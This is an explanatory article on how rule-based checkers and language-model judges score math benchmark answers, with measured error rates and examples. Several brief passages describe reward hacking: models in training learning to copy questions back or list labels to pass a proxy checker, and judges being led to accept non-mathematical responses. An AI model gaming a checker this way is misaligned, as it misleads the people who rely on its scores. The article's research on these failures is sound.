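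A difference in domain can matter even if two answers agree at every sampled value. The equations a = cx³/x and ax = cx³ agree wherever x is not zero. At x = 0, the right side of the first is undefined, while the second is true for any a. STACK treats the equations as different. It does so even when the teacher has declared x positive, because its comparison never solves the equations and so never uses that assumption.

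Rounding can make different numbers look equal. *Finite models for positive combinatorial and exponential algebra* (2024) notes that π + 20 and e^π differ by less than 0.001. The values are about 23.14159 and 23.14069, so a tolerance of 0.001 treats them as equal. A tighter tolerance separates this pair, but no fixed precision is enough for every pair. *Calcium* gives the example of exp(−e^(−e^N)), which is never exactly 1. At N = 4 it is about 2 × 10⁻²⁴ below 1, and ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about 16 digits, returns 1. Rounding can also make equal numbers look different. STACK's algebraic test fails to match 452 with 4.52 × 10², so its documentation recommends numerical tests for decimals. A tolerance that scales with the size of the answer can accept a large integer that is off by one.

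### Equal value and an acceptable answer

Even a perfect test of equality would mark some answers incorrectly. In *A comparison of equality in computer algebra and correctness in mathematical pedagogy*, Bradford, Davenport and Sangwin point out that an answer can be mathematically right without being pedagogically right. They propose asking "under which congruence is the pupil's answer equal to the teacher's?" A congruence here is a rule for which expressions count as the same, and the right rule depends on the question. The table contains invented responses and a few adapted from real test cases.

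| Question | Reference | Response | Same value? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write 6/8 in lowest terms | 3/4 | 6/8 | yes | no |
| Factor 36 − 4x² completely | 4(3 − x)(3 + x) | 36 − 4x² | yes | no |
| List the elements of a set | 2, 3, 5 | 5, 3, 2 | only as sets | yes |
| Find the midpoint of a segment | (1, 9/2) | (9/2, 1) | no | no |
| Solve x² − 3x + 2 < 0 | (1, 2) | 1 < x < 2 | yes, as a set | yes |
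| Solve x² − 3x + 2 < 0 | (1, 2) | x² − 3x + 2 < 0 | yes, as a set | no |
| Give the length | 10 cm | 10 m | only without units | no |
| Integrate x² | x³/3 + c | x³/3 + k | no | yes |
| Find 1 + 2 + … + 100 | 5050 | 1 + 2 + … + 100 | yes | no |

When a question asks for a fraction in lowest terms or a factored polynomial, a test that checks only value would accept the original expression unchanged. According to STACK's *Algebraic Form* documentation, its `LowestTerms` test ignores the reference answer, so a teacher has to add a separate test of value. STACK's factoring test checks both form and value, and accepts factors in any order. Factoring "completely" also requires a convention about which numbers are allowed, because x² − 2 has no further factors over the rational numbers but splits into (x − √2)(x + √2) over the reals. AIME problems often avoid the issue of form by asking for m +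 n when the answer is m/n in lowest terms. The fraction 3/4 then gives 7 and 6/8 gives 14, so a test of value catches the failure to reduce.

Whether order matters depends on what kind of object the answer is, and the notation may not show which kind it is. For example, (1, 2) can mean a point or an open interval, and a list separated by commas can be a set or a sequence. Zhang, Li and Fan (2024), in *MARIO Eval*, collected cases in which existing checkers went wrong over such differences. For a question about sets with the reference answer "2, 3, 5", the checkers from ToRA (a mathematical language model) and the MATH dataset both rejected "5, 3, 2". They also rejected (1.0, 4.5) for the midpoint (1, 9/2), although only the number format differed.

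Units cause checkers to accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. Math-Verify parses "10 cm" as 10, which helps when a response omits a unit that the question fixed. But a checker that drops every unit will accept 10 m when the correct answer is 10 cm, and reject 0.1 m, which is the same length as 10 cm. STACK's *Answer tests* include a separate group for quantities with dimensions.

Whether a rounded decimal is acceptable also depends on the question. One of Zhang and colleagues' cases asks for the difference between two returns on $20,000 to the nearest dollar, and the reference answer is 1599. A response of 1598.59 is closer to the true amount, which is about 1598.59 before rounding, but it isn't rounded as the question requires. In another case the reference contains √2 and 7π/4, and human annotators accepted decimals with about sixteen digits. They might well have judged 1.4 and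 5.5 differently, and if a question asked for an exact value, neither the long decimals nor the short ones would be acceptable.

An answer with a free parameter represents a family of objects, so subtraction is the wrong way to compare two such answers. Subtracting x³/3 + c from x³/3 + k leaves k − c, which is not zero, although each expression gives every antiderivative of x². STACK has a test that tries each way of matching the variables in one answer with those in the other. The number of ways grows factorially with the number of variables, so the test allows at most four. Renaming variables isn't always enough. The families π/4 + nπ and 5π/4 + nπ, where n is any integer, contain the same numbers, but matching them requires replacing n with n + 1 in the first. STACK has a separate test for integration, and in its *Int* examples this test rejects both x³/3 and x³/3 + 1 because they lack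 an arbitrary constant. STACK's developers say that making this test work in general is very difficult.

A more capable algebra system can make marking worse when the answer is an unevaluated sum. If a question asks for the value of 1 + 2 + … + 100 and the response just repeats the sum, string comparison with 5050 rejects it, but a system that can evaluate the sum finds a difference of zero and accepts it. Rejecting every unevaluated expression would be too harsh, since 2¹⁰⁰ is a good final answer to many counting problems. One version of STACK's equivalence test leaves marked operations, such as a derivative, unevaluated, but someone still has to decide for each question which operations the student was supposed to carry out.

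### Comparing by type and in one direction

*MARIO Eval* responded to these problems by identifying the type of answer before comparing. It has ten named types, including real numbers, sets, intervals, vectors, expressions and equations, and an eleventh for everything else. Rules guess the type from the reference and the response, and a function for that type compares them. The function for sets ignores order, the one for vectors compares element by element, and both use the same basic tests for numbers and expressions. If the comparison rejects the answer or fails with an error, a language model can read the question and assign a type, and the comparison runs again. If that run crashes, the language model decides whether the answers are equivalent.

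Zhang and colleagues marked one model's answers to the 5,000 MATH test problems by hand and tested the toolkit against those marks. The rules alone agreed with the human marking on 97.23% of answers, compared with 92.51% for MATH's own checker. Letting GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, assign types raised the figure to 97.88%, and letting it also judge the pairs on which the rules crashed raised it to 98.59%. The language model is given only pairs that the rules failed to match, so it can accept correct answers that the rules missed but can't reject wrong ones that they accepted. The types also don't capture everything a question asks for. If a question asks for 36 − 4x² in factored form, the unfactored answer can pass even when the type is correct, because both forms are expressions.

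Math-Verify handles restated questions differently, by treating the reference and the response unequally. It accepts the interval (1, 2) when the reference is the inequality 1 < x < 2, but rejects the inequality when the reference is the interval. Hugging Face explains that a model asked to solve an inequality could otherwise copy it back and receive credit, and that a model in training could learn to do so. The rule blocks a copied question such as x² − 3x + 2 < 0, but it also blocks 1 < x < 2, which is a complete solution. The `allow_set_relation_comp` setting can turn the restriction off, but the checker then needs another way to tell a solved inequality from an unsolved one.

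Math-Verify treats chains of equations similarly. A response that ends "a + 2z = 2z + a = 101" matches the reference 101, but a bare 101 does not match a reference that contains the whole chain. Math-Verify infers from the reference what form the answer should take, and assumes that someone has already put the reference in that form. Passing the two answers in the wrong order can therefore change the verdict, as can storing an equation as the reference when the answer should be a number.

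## How often rule-based checkers are wrong

To measure how often a checker errs on the answers models write, researchers can compare its verdicts with independent judgements of the same answers by people or a strong language model. Alternatively, they can test the checker on pairs of answers constructed to be equal or unequal.

### Recall and precision on mathematics problems

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 problems from each of four training datasets: MATH, DeepScaleR, ORZ-Math and Skywork-OR1. They collected 8,000 responses from four models. GPT-4o then read each question and labelled the extracted answer as equivalent to the reference or not. To test the labels, two people judged 1,000 answers, 200 of them from a fifth dataset, of general science questions. Their agreement with GPT-4o gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement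 and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The team used these labels to test three rule-based checkers on responses from one strong model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The checker in VERL, a library for reinforcement learning, mostly compares strings. The Qwen-Math checker and Hugging Face's Math-Verify also parse LaTeX, so they can recognise more equivalent expressions. The table gives their recall, the share of correct answers that each accepted.

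| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

Precision, the share of accepted answers that were correct, rounded to 1.00 in every case except Math-Verify on Skywork-OR1, where it was 0.99. But the checkers rejected between 5% and 22% of correct answers. The string-based checker rejected 14% on average, which matches the paper's headline figure, and the two that parse LaTeX rejected 7% to 8%. The second decimal place of precision is unreliable, because GPT-4o labelled the answers and its mistakes may be as common as the wrong acceptances it found.

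Two of the rejected answers were equal to the reference but written in a different form. In one problem, the task is to count the points inside an n-sided polygon where its diagonals cross. The reference is C_n^4, the number of ways to choose four of the n corners, and the response gave the same quantity as n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24. A program has to read C_n^4 as a binomial coefficient, rather than as a variable C with a subscript and an exponent, before it can use algebra to show that the two are equal. In the other problem, the task is to find an angle. The reference is π/4 and the response was 45°, which is equal once the checker converts degrees to radians.

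Recall also depended on which model wrote the responses. Math-Verify's recall averaged 0.92 on the two models that reason at length and was higher on the two weaker ones. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to stronger models solving harder problems, whose answers are harder to compare. A checker with this weakness lowers the scores of the best models most. Recall was lowest on the general science questions, at 0.35 for VERL, 0.47 for Math-Verify and 0.58 for Qwen-Math. Among the mathematics collections, it was lowest on Skywork-OR1. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that Math-Verify can still err on unusual formatting and on problems with several answers.

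### Looking again at the rejections

Nearly all the errors are rejections, so researchers can save work by re-examining only the answers that a checker rejected. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this with responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which wrote four for each of the more than 250,000 problems in the Big-Math-RL-Verified dataset. Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker common in training software, rejected 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer. Two language models judged these again, and the team counted a rejection as mistaken only if both models called the answer correct. By that standard, 87,000 of the rejections (38.5%) were mistaken.

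The team read 200 of those 87,000 answers and found one that was wrong. This supports the labels on the answers that both models accepted, but it doesn't cover the answers that one or both models rejected, so the true number of mistaken rejections by the checker could be higher. The most common cause of these mistakes was natural language in the reference or the response, followed by formatting differences and then differences in notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other. The share of rejections that were mistaken also varied by source, and it was more than half in a problem set called CN_K12.

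Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *StudyBench*, used the same design on a physics benchmark and found a far lower recall. Qwen3-8B answered each of the 280 parts of 90 olympiad problems 24 times, giving 6,720 answers. A rule-based stage, with different rules for each of nine answer types, accepted 739 of them. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash then judged the other 5,981 and accepted 1,753. If all of these acceptances are right, Qwen3-8B gave 2,492 correct answers, and the rules accepted 739/2,492 = 29.65% of them.

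That figure measures agreement with a language model, since nobody labelled the answers by hand. Chen and colleagues also assumed that every answer the rules accepted was correct, so the precision of 1 they report follows from that assumption. Answer judges also make mistakes, but even if half of the 1,753 rescued answers were wrong, the recall of the rules would still be only about 46%.

Part of the gap arises because the judge used a looser standard. Its instructions allowed an error of about 2% on estimates and let a physical constant's symbol stand for its value. Many of the answers that only the judge accepted were equations, intervals, numbers or short phrases, and some differed from the reference only in writing k for k_B, the Boltzmann constant. On multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, the two stages agreed almost perfectly. The 29.65% figure is therefore a poor guide to a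 contest like the AIME, where every answer is an integer.

### Why the published rates seem to disagree

Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers, while Xu and colleagues found that 38.5% of rejected answers were correct. These figures can't be compared directly because the second depends on the model as well as the checker. A better model gives fewer wrong answers, so mistaken rejections make up a larger share of all rejections.

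Let a be the share of responses whose final answer is correct, and r the checker's recall. If the checker never accepts a wrong answer, its rejections consist of the correct answers it missed, a(1 − r), and all the wrong answers, 1 − a. The share of rejections that are mistaken is then

a(1 − r) / (a(1 − r) + 1 − a)

The table applies this to 1,000 responses and a checker with a recall of 0.90.

| Model's true accuracy | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | Share of rejections that are mistaken |
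|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 500 | 9% |
| 70% | 70 | 300 | 19% |
| 90% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 97% | 97 | 30 | 76% |

Every row uses the same checker. On a benchmark that models have almost solved, most of the recorded failures can be checker errors, so it is worth reading them before drawing conclusions about what a model can't do.

The *TinyV* result is in line with the others when roughly converted to recall. Four responses to each of 250,000 problems make a million. If nearly all of them had a box and Prime Verifier accepted no wrong answers, it accepted 774,000 correct answers and rejected 87,000, for a recall of 774/861, or 0.90. If 100,000 of the million had no box, the recall on the boxed ones would be 0.89. In *StudyBench*, the 1,753 rescued answers are 29.31% of the rejections, a smaller share than the 38.5% in *TinyV*, although the recall was about a third as high. The share was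 smaller because Qwen3-8B got most of the physics questions wrong, so many of the rejections were correct.

Researchers have mixed up these totals in print. *TinyV* reports in its abstract that over 38% of model-generated responses are false negatives, but that figure is a share of rejected responses. As a share of all responses, it is closer to 9%. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe the 38% correctly in their text, but a figure caption gives it as a false-negative rate, which they define as the probability that a checker rejects a correct answer, or 1 − r. Xin, whose 2026 audit is discussed next, cites Cai and colleagues for false-negative rates near 38%. A reader who took that number for 1 − r would think the checker missed more than a third of correct answers, when it probably missed about a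 tenth.

### Rewriting answers without changing their meaning

*Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin's audit from September 2026, tests checkers without using labels from people or models. A program rewrites reference answers in ways known to either preserve or change their meaning, so a checker is wrong if it rejects an equivalent answer or accepts one whose meaning has changed. Xin applied 43 such transformations, in 14 groups, to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers. Of these answers, 2,990 came from GSM8K, MATH and Big-Math. Xin generated the other 2,000 because sets and intervals made up only 0.1% of the existing ones.

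Two of the four checkers were Math-Verify with different settings. The third was a string normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project. The fourth was a cascade that compares strings, then numbers, then algebraic expressions in SymPy. Xin scored each one only on the kinds of rewriting that it claims to handle, so a string normaliser lost nothing for failing to find a boxed answer. These are the results for rewrites that preserved the meaning:

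| Checker | Rewrites | Accepted | Returned a verdict | Accepted, out of those judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 28,570 | 95.2% | 100% | 95.2% |
| Cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX (default) | 31,266 | 79.9% | 100% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 22,953 | 53.8% | 100% | 53.8% |

The figures, which range from 53.8% to 95.2%, aren't quite comparable because the number of rewrites differs. But on 31,266 pairs that both versions of Math-Verify judged, they disagreed 49.9% of the time. Someone trying to reproduce a score therefore needs to know the library's settings as well as its name.

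The cascade never rejected a correct rewrite. It failed only by returning no verdict, usually because it could not parse the text, and unreduced fractions caused just over half of these failures. The string normaliser always returned a verdict and was wrong 4.8% of the time. An evaluator can spot a missing verdict, but a mistaken rejection looks like any other rejection. Counting crashes as rejections also makes a checker look more accurate on wrong answers than it is, because a program that crashed on all of them would appear to have rejected them all.

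Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of Math-Verify's failures in its default setting. It accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop or a line break. Xin concludes that the main problem is text cleanup, which is easy to fix, rather than parsing mathematics.

That conclusion depends heavily on the mix of tests. About half of the rewrites, 15,704 of 31,266, altered whitespace or punctuation, and the checker rejected 37.2% of them. It rejected a similar share of rewritten sets, 37.5%, but there were only 634, so they added few failures. It rejected about 2.8% of all rewrites outside the whitespace and punctuation group. Its overall acceptance rate could therefore be near 97% for a model whose answers don't vary in whitespace or punctuation, and much lower on a benchmark where many answers are sets.

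Nobody knows how often each kind of variation appears in real responses, so the audit can't give error rates for real responses. For example, a full stop at the end of a sentence usually falls outside the box, so a program that copies only the box's contents leaves it out. The rewrites also start from the reference answer and change how it is written, whereas a model may reach a different-looking formula by another route. Xin therefore doesn't estimate the effect on any model's score. The ranking of the checkers also depends on the sample. Without the 2,000 generated answers, acceptance rates ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the cascade moved just ahead of the string normaliser.

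### Errors that repeat on the same problem

In a follow-up, *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) had people label 5,556 answers that Qwen2.5-1.5B gave to problems from GSM8K, MATH and a larger collection, DeepMath-103K. Exact string matching agreed with the human labels on 75.9% of the answers, and a version that ignored spacing and some LaTeX differences agreed on 89.5%. A numerical checker could judge only 30.9% of the answers, and it agreed with the human labels on 98.2% of those. Xin selected answers by their form and by whether the checkers agreed with one another, so these figures aren't rates for ordinary responses either.

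The study's main finding is that errors cluster by problem. Across 24,998 problems with eight responses each, Xin estimated a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's errors on responses to the same problem. At that correlation, eight verdicts carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Xin acknowledges that shared difficulty may account for some of the correlation. Another cause is that a model tends to write its answer to a given problem in the same form each time, so a checker that can't parse that form rejects every correct response.

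Xu and colleagues saw the effect of this while training models on 5,000 difficult problems with eight responses to each. Early in training, Prime Verifier found no correct response for 50% of the problems, compared with 35% according to the language-model labels. Averaging a score over several responses, as MathArena does, reduces random variation but leaves much of this error.

### A tolerance that accepts wrong integers

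Xin's audit also included 1,287 answers that were off by one. Three of the checkers rejected all of them. The cascade accepted 206, or 16.0%, because its numerical stage uses a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴. It accepts a response x for a reference y when

|x − y| ≤ 10⁻⁴ × |y|

The cascade permits a difference of 10⁻⁴ times the reference answer. For a reference of 1,000, the permitted difference is 0.1, so the cascade rejects 1,001. For a reference of 10,000, the permitted difference is 1, so it accepts 10,001. For a reference of 1,000,000, the permitted difference is 100, so 1,000,100 would also pass.

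The cascade accepted all 206 off-by-one answers whose reference was 10,000 or more and none of the 1,081 whose reference was smaller, so the overall figure of 16.0% depends only on how many large integers a test contains. No AIME answer is large enough to trigger the error, but a problem asking for the number of ways to choose 8 objects from 16 has the answer 12,870, and the cascade would also accept 12,871. Comparing integers exactly would remove the error without affecting the tolerance for decimals.

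### Which way the errors go

On mathematics, rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reach the same conclusion about rules that match answers in *Checking the Checkers*, an October survey of 58 studies of checkers used in training. They cite the work of Huang and Xu and their colleagues, as well as a test on MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives. Scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard also rose when Hugging Face replaced a weak checker with a better one, which fits this pattern.

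Rule-based checkers tend to err by rejecting correct answers because they give credit only when a rule finds a match, and they score anything they can't parse or simplify as 0. They accept a wrong answer when a rule ignores something that matters, such as the last digit of a large integer, a unit or an instruction to factor, or when a loose extraction rule picks up a number that isn't the response's final answer.

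Gupta and Joshi found another exception in rules that test a proxy for what an evaluator wants. In one logic benchmark, models were supposed to infer a general rule from examples, but the checker tested only whether their output labeled each example correctly. Models trained with this checker learned to list the labels one by one, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. The survey concludes that the direction of a checker's error depends on what it tests and who built it, not on whether it uses rules.

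Most of the precision figures also come from fixed sets of responses. A model trained against a checker may learn to produce the rare wrong answers that pass. Gupta and Joshi treat this as a hypothesis for checkers that compare with a reference answer, because the direct evidence comes mainly from a checker that had no reference answer. In an ordinary evaluation, where no model has been trained against the checker, a rule-based score is more likely to be too low than too high if the reference answers are right.

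## Language models as judges of answers

Rule-based checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers that they can't parse or simplify. A language model doesn't need a fixed rule for every notation, so it can match 45° with π/4, or "one hundred" with 100. Many evaluators therefore use an answer judge, a language model that takes a response and the reference answer and outputs whether they agree.

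### What a judge receives and returns

A judge's prompt usually contains the question, the reference answer, and either the whole response or the answer extracted from it. The judge can use the question to decide whether (1, 2) is a point or an interval, or whether a rounded decimal is acceptable. In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a prompt that covers several cases in which rules fail. If a response contains more than one answer, GPT-4o must check whether a later one corrects an earlier one, and judge the final one. It must accept a mathematically equivalent answer in a different format, and reject a response whose final answer is unclear.

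The prompt also limits what the judge may consider. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) note in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* that most prompts cover only the final answer. A judge that follows such a prompt passes a correct answer even when the reasoning is invalid, just as a rule-based checker does. In their own prompt, they also told GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, to treat the reference as correct. An answer judge therefore extracts and compares answers, but it doesn't correct errors in the reference or check the reasoning.

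A program still has to read the judge's verdict. Chen and colleagues asked for a short structured reply containing "Correct" or "Incorrect", while GPT-5 mini returned the answer it had extracted, its reasoning and its verdict in separate fields. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of judges, limited the reply to 8 tokens in some runs. Models that write out their reasoning first, such as Qwen3, produced no valid verdict within that limit.

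### Rules first, then a judge

*MARIO Eval* and *StudyBench* apply rules to every response and send a judge only the ones that the rules reject. Rules take little compute and are almost always right when they accept an answer. Huang and colleagues found that small judges can overthink easy comparisons that rules settle at once. However, any wrong answers that the rules accept still count as correct, because the judge never checks them.

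Huang and colleagues tested ten judges on answers that Math-Verify had rejected. Random guessing had a precision of 0.17 on these answers, so about one in six was correct. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a general model not trained as a judge, accepted 59% of the correct answers, and 79% of the answers it accepted were correct. For general-verifier, a trained judge, the figures were 86% and 90%.

Even the weaker judge improves the combined result. If 700 of 1,000 responses are correct and the rules accept 651 of them and no wrong ones, the judge receives 49 correct and 300 wrong answers. At the rates just given, it accepts about 29 of the correct answers and 8 of the wrong ones. Recall rises from 93% to 97%, and precision falls from 100% to 98.8%. Huang and colleagues measured a similar trade-off, with recall about three points higher and precision still above 98%.

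*Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) first compares answers with SymPy, then has Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash vote on the ones SymPy rejects. People also inspect 30% of the cases that reach the vote, and the paper treats their labels as ground truth. A vote adds less than it seems to if the judges tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models, used as judges, were worth only about two independent votes.

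### Prompted and trained judges

An evaluator can prompt a general model to compare answers or train a smaller one just for that task. xVerify is a family of trained judges with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues collected 191,600 responses from 19 models and selected some for training and testing. GPT-4o labelled each selected response twice, using different prompts. People labelled all the test responses, but in the training set they labelled only responses to the harder mathematics problems and those where GPT-4o's two labels differed. The team also rewrote answers in equivalent forms, such as 2.7 × 10³ for 2700, which brought the training set to 43,204 examples.

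On the mathematics part of the test set, the 7-billion-parameter xVerify agreed with the human labels on 96.4% of responses, compared with 95.8% for GPT-4o and 86.7% for Math-Verify. Running GPT-4o on the whole test set of about 6,000 responses cost $13.09.

A further set drew on benchmarks excluded from the training data. On its mathematics questions, the same xVerify model agreed with 94.9% of the labels and GPT-4o with 94.8%, but these percentages make the task look easier than it was. A rule-based checker from the DeepSeek-Math project agreed with 79.8% of the labels while finding hardly any correct answers, which is possible only if at least 78% of the answers were wrong. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, does not count correct rejections of wrong answers. xVerify and GPT-4o both had an F1 score of 87.9%, and Math-Verify had 64.2%.

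Li and colleagues tested xVerify independently on their own benchmark, VerifyBench, which is different from the benchmark of the same name in *VerifyBench* (2025). Theirs has 3,989 questions from university courses and academic competitions, each with a response from the reasoning model QwQ-32B and a human label. The table gives the share of verdicts that matched the labels when judges received the full response and could write up to about 4,000 tokens.

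| Judge | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify, 9 billion parameters (trained) | 82.8% | 94.0% | 96.2% | 90.0% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B (trained) | 76.2% | 88.8% | 80.7% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-14B (prompted) | 85.4% | 97.0% | 92.6% | 84.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (prompted) | 81.1% | 95.4% | 85.3% | 62.3% |

The xVerify model in the table had scored 95.9% on mathematics in its developers' own test, 13 points higher than its score here. Qwen3-14B, which can reason through a comparison before judging it, did best on mathematics without any training as a judge.

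Li and colleagues conclude that trained judges are strict and general models more lenient. The xVerify models fit this description, since they accepted only 54% to 65% of the correct mathematics answers. The evidence on general models is less clear. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has a mathematics recall of 92% with the 8-token limit and 48% with the longer one, yet its accuracy is 78% with both. One of the recall figures may be a mistake, because the model gives its verdict directly and the limit should hardly matter.

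Other studies compare judges with rules directly. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) collected 168 answers on which the rule-based Math-Verify disagreed with OpenAI's o3 as a judge, and human labels agreed with o3 on 94% of them. The reference answers were equations, sets, matrices and similar objects, which rules handle badly. In *Rethinking Math Reasoning Evaluation*, Yosef, Anschel and colleagues (2026) showed symbolic comparison failing in two popular frameworks, Lighteval and SimpleRL, and reported clear improvements with a judge. The labelled disagreements are stronger evidence, because examples of failures show where rules break down but not how often.

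### Two judges and five models

Changing the judge can also change which model ranks first. Ballon and colleagues showed this with Omni-MATH, a collection of 4,428 olympiad-level problems whose creators also trained Omni-Judge to judge answers to them.

The team first had a mathematician with PhD-level training read every problem twice, checking that it contained a question, could be solved from the information given, and had an answer that a judge could compare with a reference. They edited 647 problems, for example by restoring missing information, and tagged 247 as unsuitable for ordinary answer matching: 115 asked for a proof, 61 relied on an image, 54 asked for an estimate, and 25 were unusable. Some problems fell into more than one group. The revised collection is called Omni-MATH-2. The team did not systematically check the reference answers.

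Five models then answered the remaining 4,181 problems, and Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini each scored every response. The last three columns show Omni-Judge's score minus GPT-5 mini's, in percentage points, for all problems, the easiest quarter and the hardest quarter.

| Model | GPT-5 mini | Omni-Judge | All problems | Easiest quarter | Hardest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.9% | 83.4% | −6.5 | −3.3 | −12.0 |
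| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.9% | 87.0% | +0.1 | −1.5 | +3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 84.5% | 83.5% | −1.1 | −2.3 | +2.3 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 83.0% | 77.5% | −5.5 | −3.1 | −9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 74.9% | −4.4 | −2.5 | −6.7 |

Omni-Judge ranked Kimi K2 Thinking first, 3.6 points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, while GPT-5 mini ranked Gemini first by 3.1 points. For four of the models, the gap between the two judges' scores was widest on the hardest problems. For GPT-5, the gap was the same on the easiest and hardest problems.

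The two judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, but their scores for it differ by the equivalent of only 44 answers. These numbers imply that GPT-5 mini accepted about 190 answers that Omni-Judge rejected, and Omni-Judge accepted about 150 that GPT-5 mini rejected, so most of the disagreements cancelled out in the scores.

Two mathematicians read 100 of the 338 disagreements. They traced 14 to errors in the dataset, usually a wrong or incomplete reference answer. In the remaining cases, Omni-Judge was wrong 81 times and GPT-5 mini 3 times, so Omni-Judge made 96.4% of the errors. It usually erred by failing to assess equivalence correctly, sometimes in very simple cases. For example, it rejected (3 + √93)/6 when the reference was 1/2 + √93/6, though a computer algebra system can show that the two are equal by subtracting one from the other.

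The 96.4% is a share of the answers on which the judges disagreed, which were only 8.1% of GPT-5's answers, so it is not Omni-Judge's overall error rate. The mathematicians did not read the answers on which the judges agreed. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini come from the same developer, so they may share mistakes that this method would miss. The mathematicians read only GPT-5's answers, although the choice of judge affected the scores of Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude far more than GPT-5's.

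### An equality that takes a proof

One disagreement concerned a problem from a Chinese team selection test. It asks for the smallest possible value of Σ min(aᵢ, 2i − 1), where a₁, …, aₙ are the numbers 1 to n in some order. The reference answer is the sum Σ min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1) for i from 1 to n. GPT-5 answered ⌈n(n + 1)/3⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to an integer.

| n | Terms of the reference sum | Total | n(n + 1)/3 | Rounded up |
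|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 + 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 + 2 + 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 | 7 | 6.67 | 7 |
| 5 | 1 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 1 + 3 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

Six matching values don't prove that the formulas always agree, but comparing n with n + 3 does:

1. The sum for n + 3 starts with 1 and ends with 2 + 1. Each of the n terms between them is 2 more than the corresponding term in the sum for n. The total therefore grows by 1 + 2 + 1 + 2n = 2n + 4.
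2. The expression n(n + 1)/3 grows by ((n + 3)(n + 4) − n(n + 1))/3, which is also 2n + 4. This is an integer, so the rounded value grows by the same amount.
3. The formulas agree at n = 1, 2 and 3, so they agree for every n.

Omni-Judge rejected GPT-5's answer because it contained a rounding function and the reference did not. GPT-5 mini accepted it after splitting the sum at the point where the smaller term changes. Ballon and colleagues had two mathematicians confirm, with help from several language models, that the answer and the reference were equal, so the check took some work even for experts.

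### When judges accept wrong answers

Rule-based checkers rarely accept wrong answers, but some language-model judges often do. Gupta and Joshi cite a MATH-500 test of rule-based checkers that also included a language-model judge, which accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones.

With these error rates, the judge would score a model with 50% true accuracy at 58.7% and one with 90% true accuracy at 78.8%, halving the gap between them. The rule-based checker, with 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, would score them at 44.8% and 80.6%. Both scores are too low, but they preserve most of the gap.

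Other judges make the opposite mistake and reject correct answers. Gupta and Joshi also cite a test in which AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score solutions, rejected 39.2% of correct responses but accepted only 2.0% of incorrect ones. Huang and colleagues report precision of 0.66 to 0.90 for judges and above 0.99 for rules. These figures make the judges look worse than they are, because the judges received only answers that Math-Verify had rejected, most of them wrong, whereas the rules received every answer. The same judges would have higher precision over all responses.

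Some judges can also be led to accept responses that contain no mathematics at all.

### How far a stronger judge helps

In the Omni-MATH-2 disagreements, replacing Omni-Judge with GPT-5 mini would have corrected 81 mistakes and introduced 3. A stronger judge can read unfamiliar notation, recognize when a solution changes its answer, and do algebra that a weaker judge skips. If the stronger judge is slow or expensive, the evaluator can still use rules for the easy cases.

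A judge model can't fix a faulty question or reference answer when its instructions tell it to treat them as correct. GPT-5 pointed out that 28 of the 61 problems with images could not be solved without the missing picture or data. As judges, GPT-5 mini marked all 28 of these responses wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. Another problem asked for an estimate of how many integers up to a million have a certain property. GPT-5 gave 143,498, while the exact number is 130,348. The contest's formula awards about 18.4 points for that estimate and 25 for an exact answer, but Omni-Judge marked it incorrect.

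Comparing two answers is often easier than solving the problem. In the summation example, the judge only had to show that two formulas agree, not that their value is the smallest possible. A program could also have tested the formulas on the first thousand values of n, and agreement on all of them would be strong evidence, though not proof, that the formulas are equal.

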